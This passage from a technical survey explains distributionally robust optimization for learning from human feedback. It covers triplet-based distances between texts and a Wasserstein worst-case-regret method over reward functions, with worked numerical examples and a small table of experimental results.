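
Comparisons between texts avoid some of this, because they need no preference labels. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) describes a version that learns from triplets, each consisting of a point, one that should be near it and one that should be farther away. An annotator could say that the correct dose is closer to its paraphrase than to the fourfold dose without saying which answer is best. Some of these judgments will be mistaken, and both that work and *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*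 (2017) use robust optimization to limit the effect on the learned cost. The learned distance would still depend on the annotators' idea of closeness. If they consider a blunt refusal and a polite one equivalent, the distance between the two will be small, even if users care about the difference.

### Distances between rewards

One can also keep the texts fixed and let the adversary change how much people value them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* represents a reward function as the vector of rewards it gives to all possible responses to a prompt, and measures the distance between two reward functions by a norm of the difference between their vectors. At each prompt, the ball contains every distribution over reward functions within distance $\delta$ of a learned reward model. Each distribution represents a population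 of users who may value the same response differently.

A policy's performance depends only on the population's average reward, so the ball reduces to all vectors within $\delta$ of the learned one. A population split between two opposite tastes therefore counts the same as an indifferent one.

For a single pair of responses, a ball over rewards is a ball over labels whose radius depends on the reward gap. Suppose the total change in rewards is at most 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability can then fall from 0.50 to 0.27 for an evenly split pair, from 0.88 to 0.73 for a reward gap of 2, and only from 0.98 to 0.95 for a gap of 4. DPO-PRO's chi-squared ball is also widest when preferences are nearly evenly split.

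The method trains by reinforcement learning, not DPO, and it minimizes worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case reward. Regret is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy for the same reward function. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, which sums absolute changes, the worst case adds all of $\delta$ to the reward of one response, the one with the largest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, where $\hat r_i$ is the response's learned reward and $\pi_i$ its probability.

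Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, and $\delta=1$. A policy that always gives the first has a worst-case regret of 0.5, because the second's true reward may be 2.5. Worst-case regret is lowest, at 0.375, when the policy gives the first response with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. Maximizing the worst-case reward would split the probability evenly between the two. The even split is more cautious than necessary if the reward model has ranked the responses correctly, and the paper proves that in such cases minimizing regret never gives a lower true reward than maximizing the worst-case reward.

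This construction needs no distance between texts, but it implies an odd model of how people's preferences change. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the distance is small if users come to love one particular string, but if they come to favour cautious answers in general, it grows with the number of cautious strings. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest single change, describes a shift in taste better, since every cautious answer can gain $\delta$ at once. However, the paper shows that a radius $\delta$ under $\ell_\infty$ leads to the same policy as a radius $2\delta$ under $\ell_1$, so the choice of norm doesn't matter for the policy once the radius is adjusted. In the example, guarding against one answer gaining 1 is equivalent to guarding against every reward moving by up to 0.5.

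In the experiments, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on the scores of a small reward model, and a larger reward model judged the results. Each method's score is its highest improvement over the starting model according to the larger one:

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, with a radius that grows during training | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 1.27 |
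| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The radius grows as the policy moves away from the reference, since the learned reward is less reliable there. The developers based their initial estimate of its size on the average disagreement between the small reward model and the stronger one on a pilot set, then tuned the remaining settings on validation prompts scored by the stronger model. A team with only one reward model, or only a fixed set of comparisons as in DPO, could not calibrate the radius this way.
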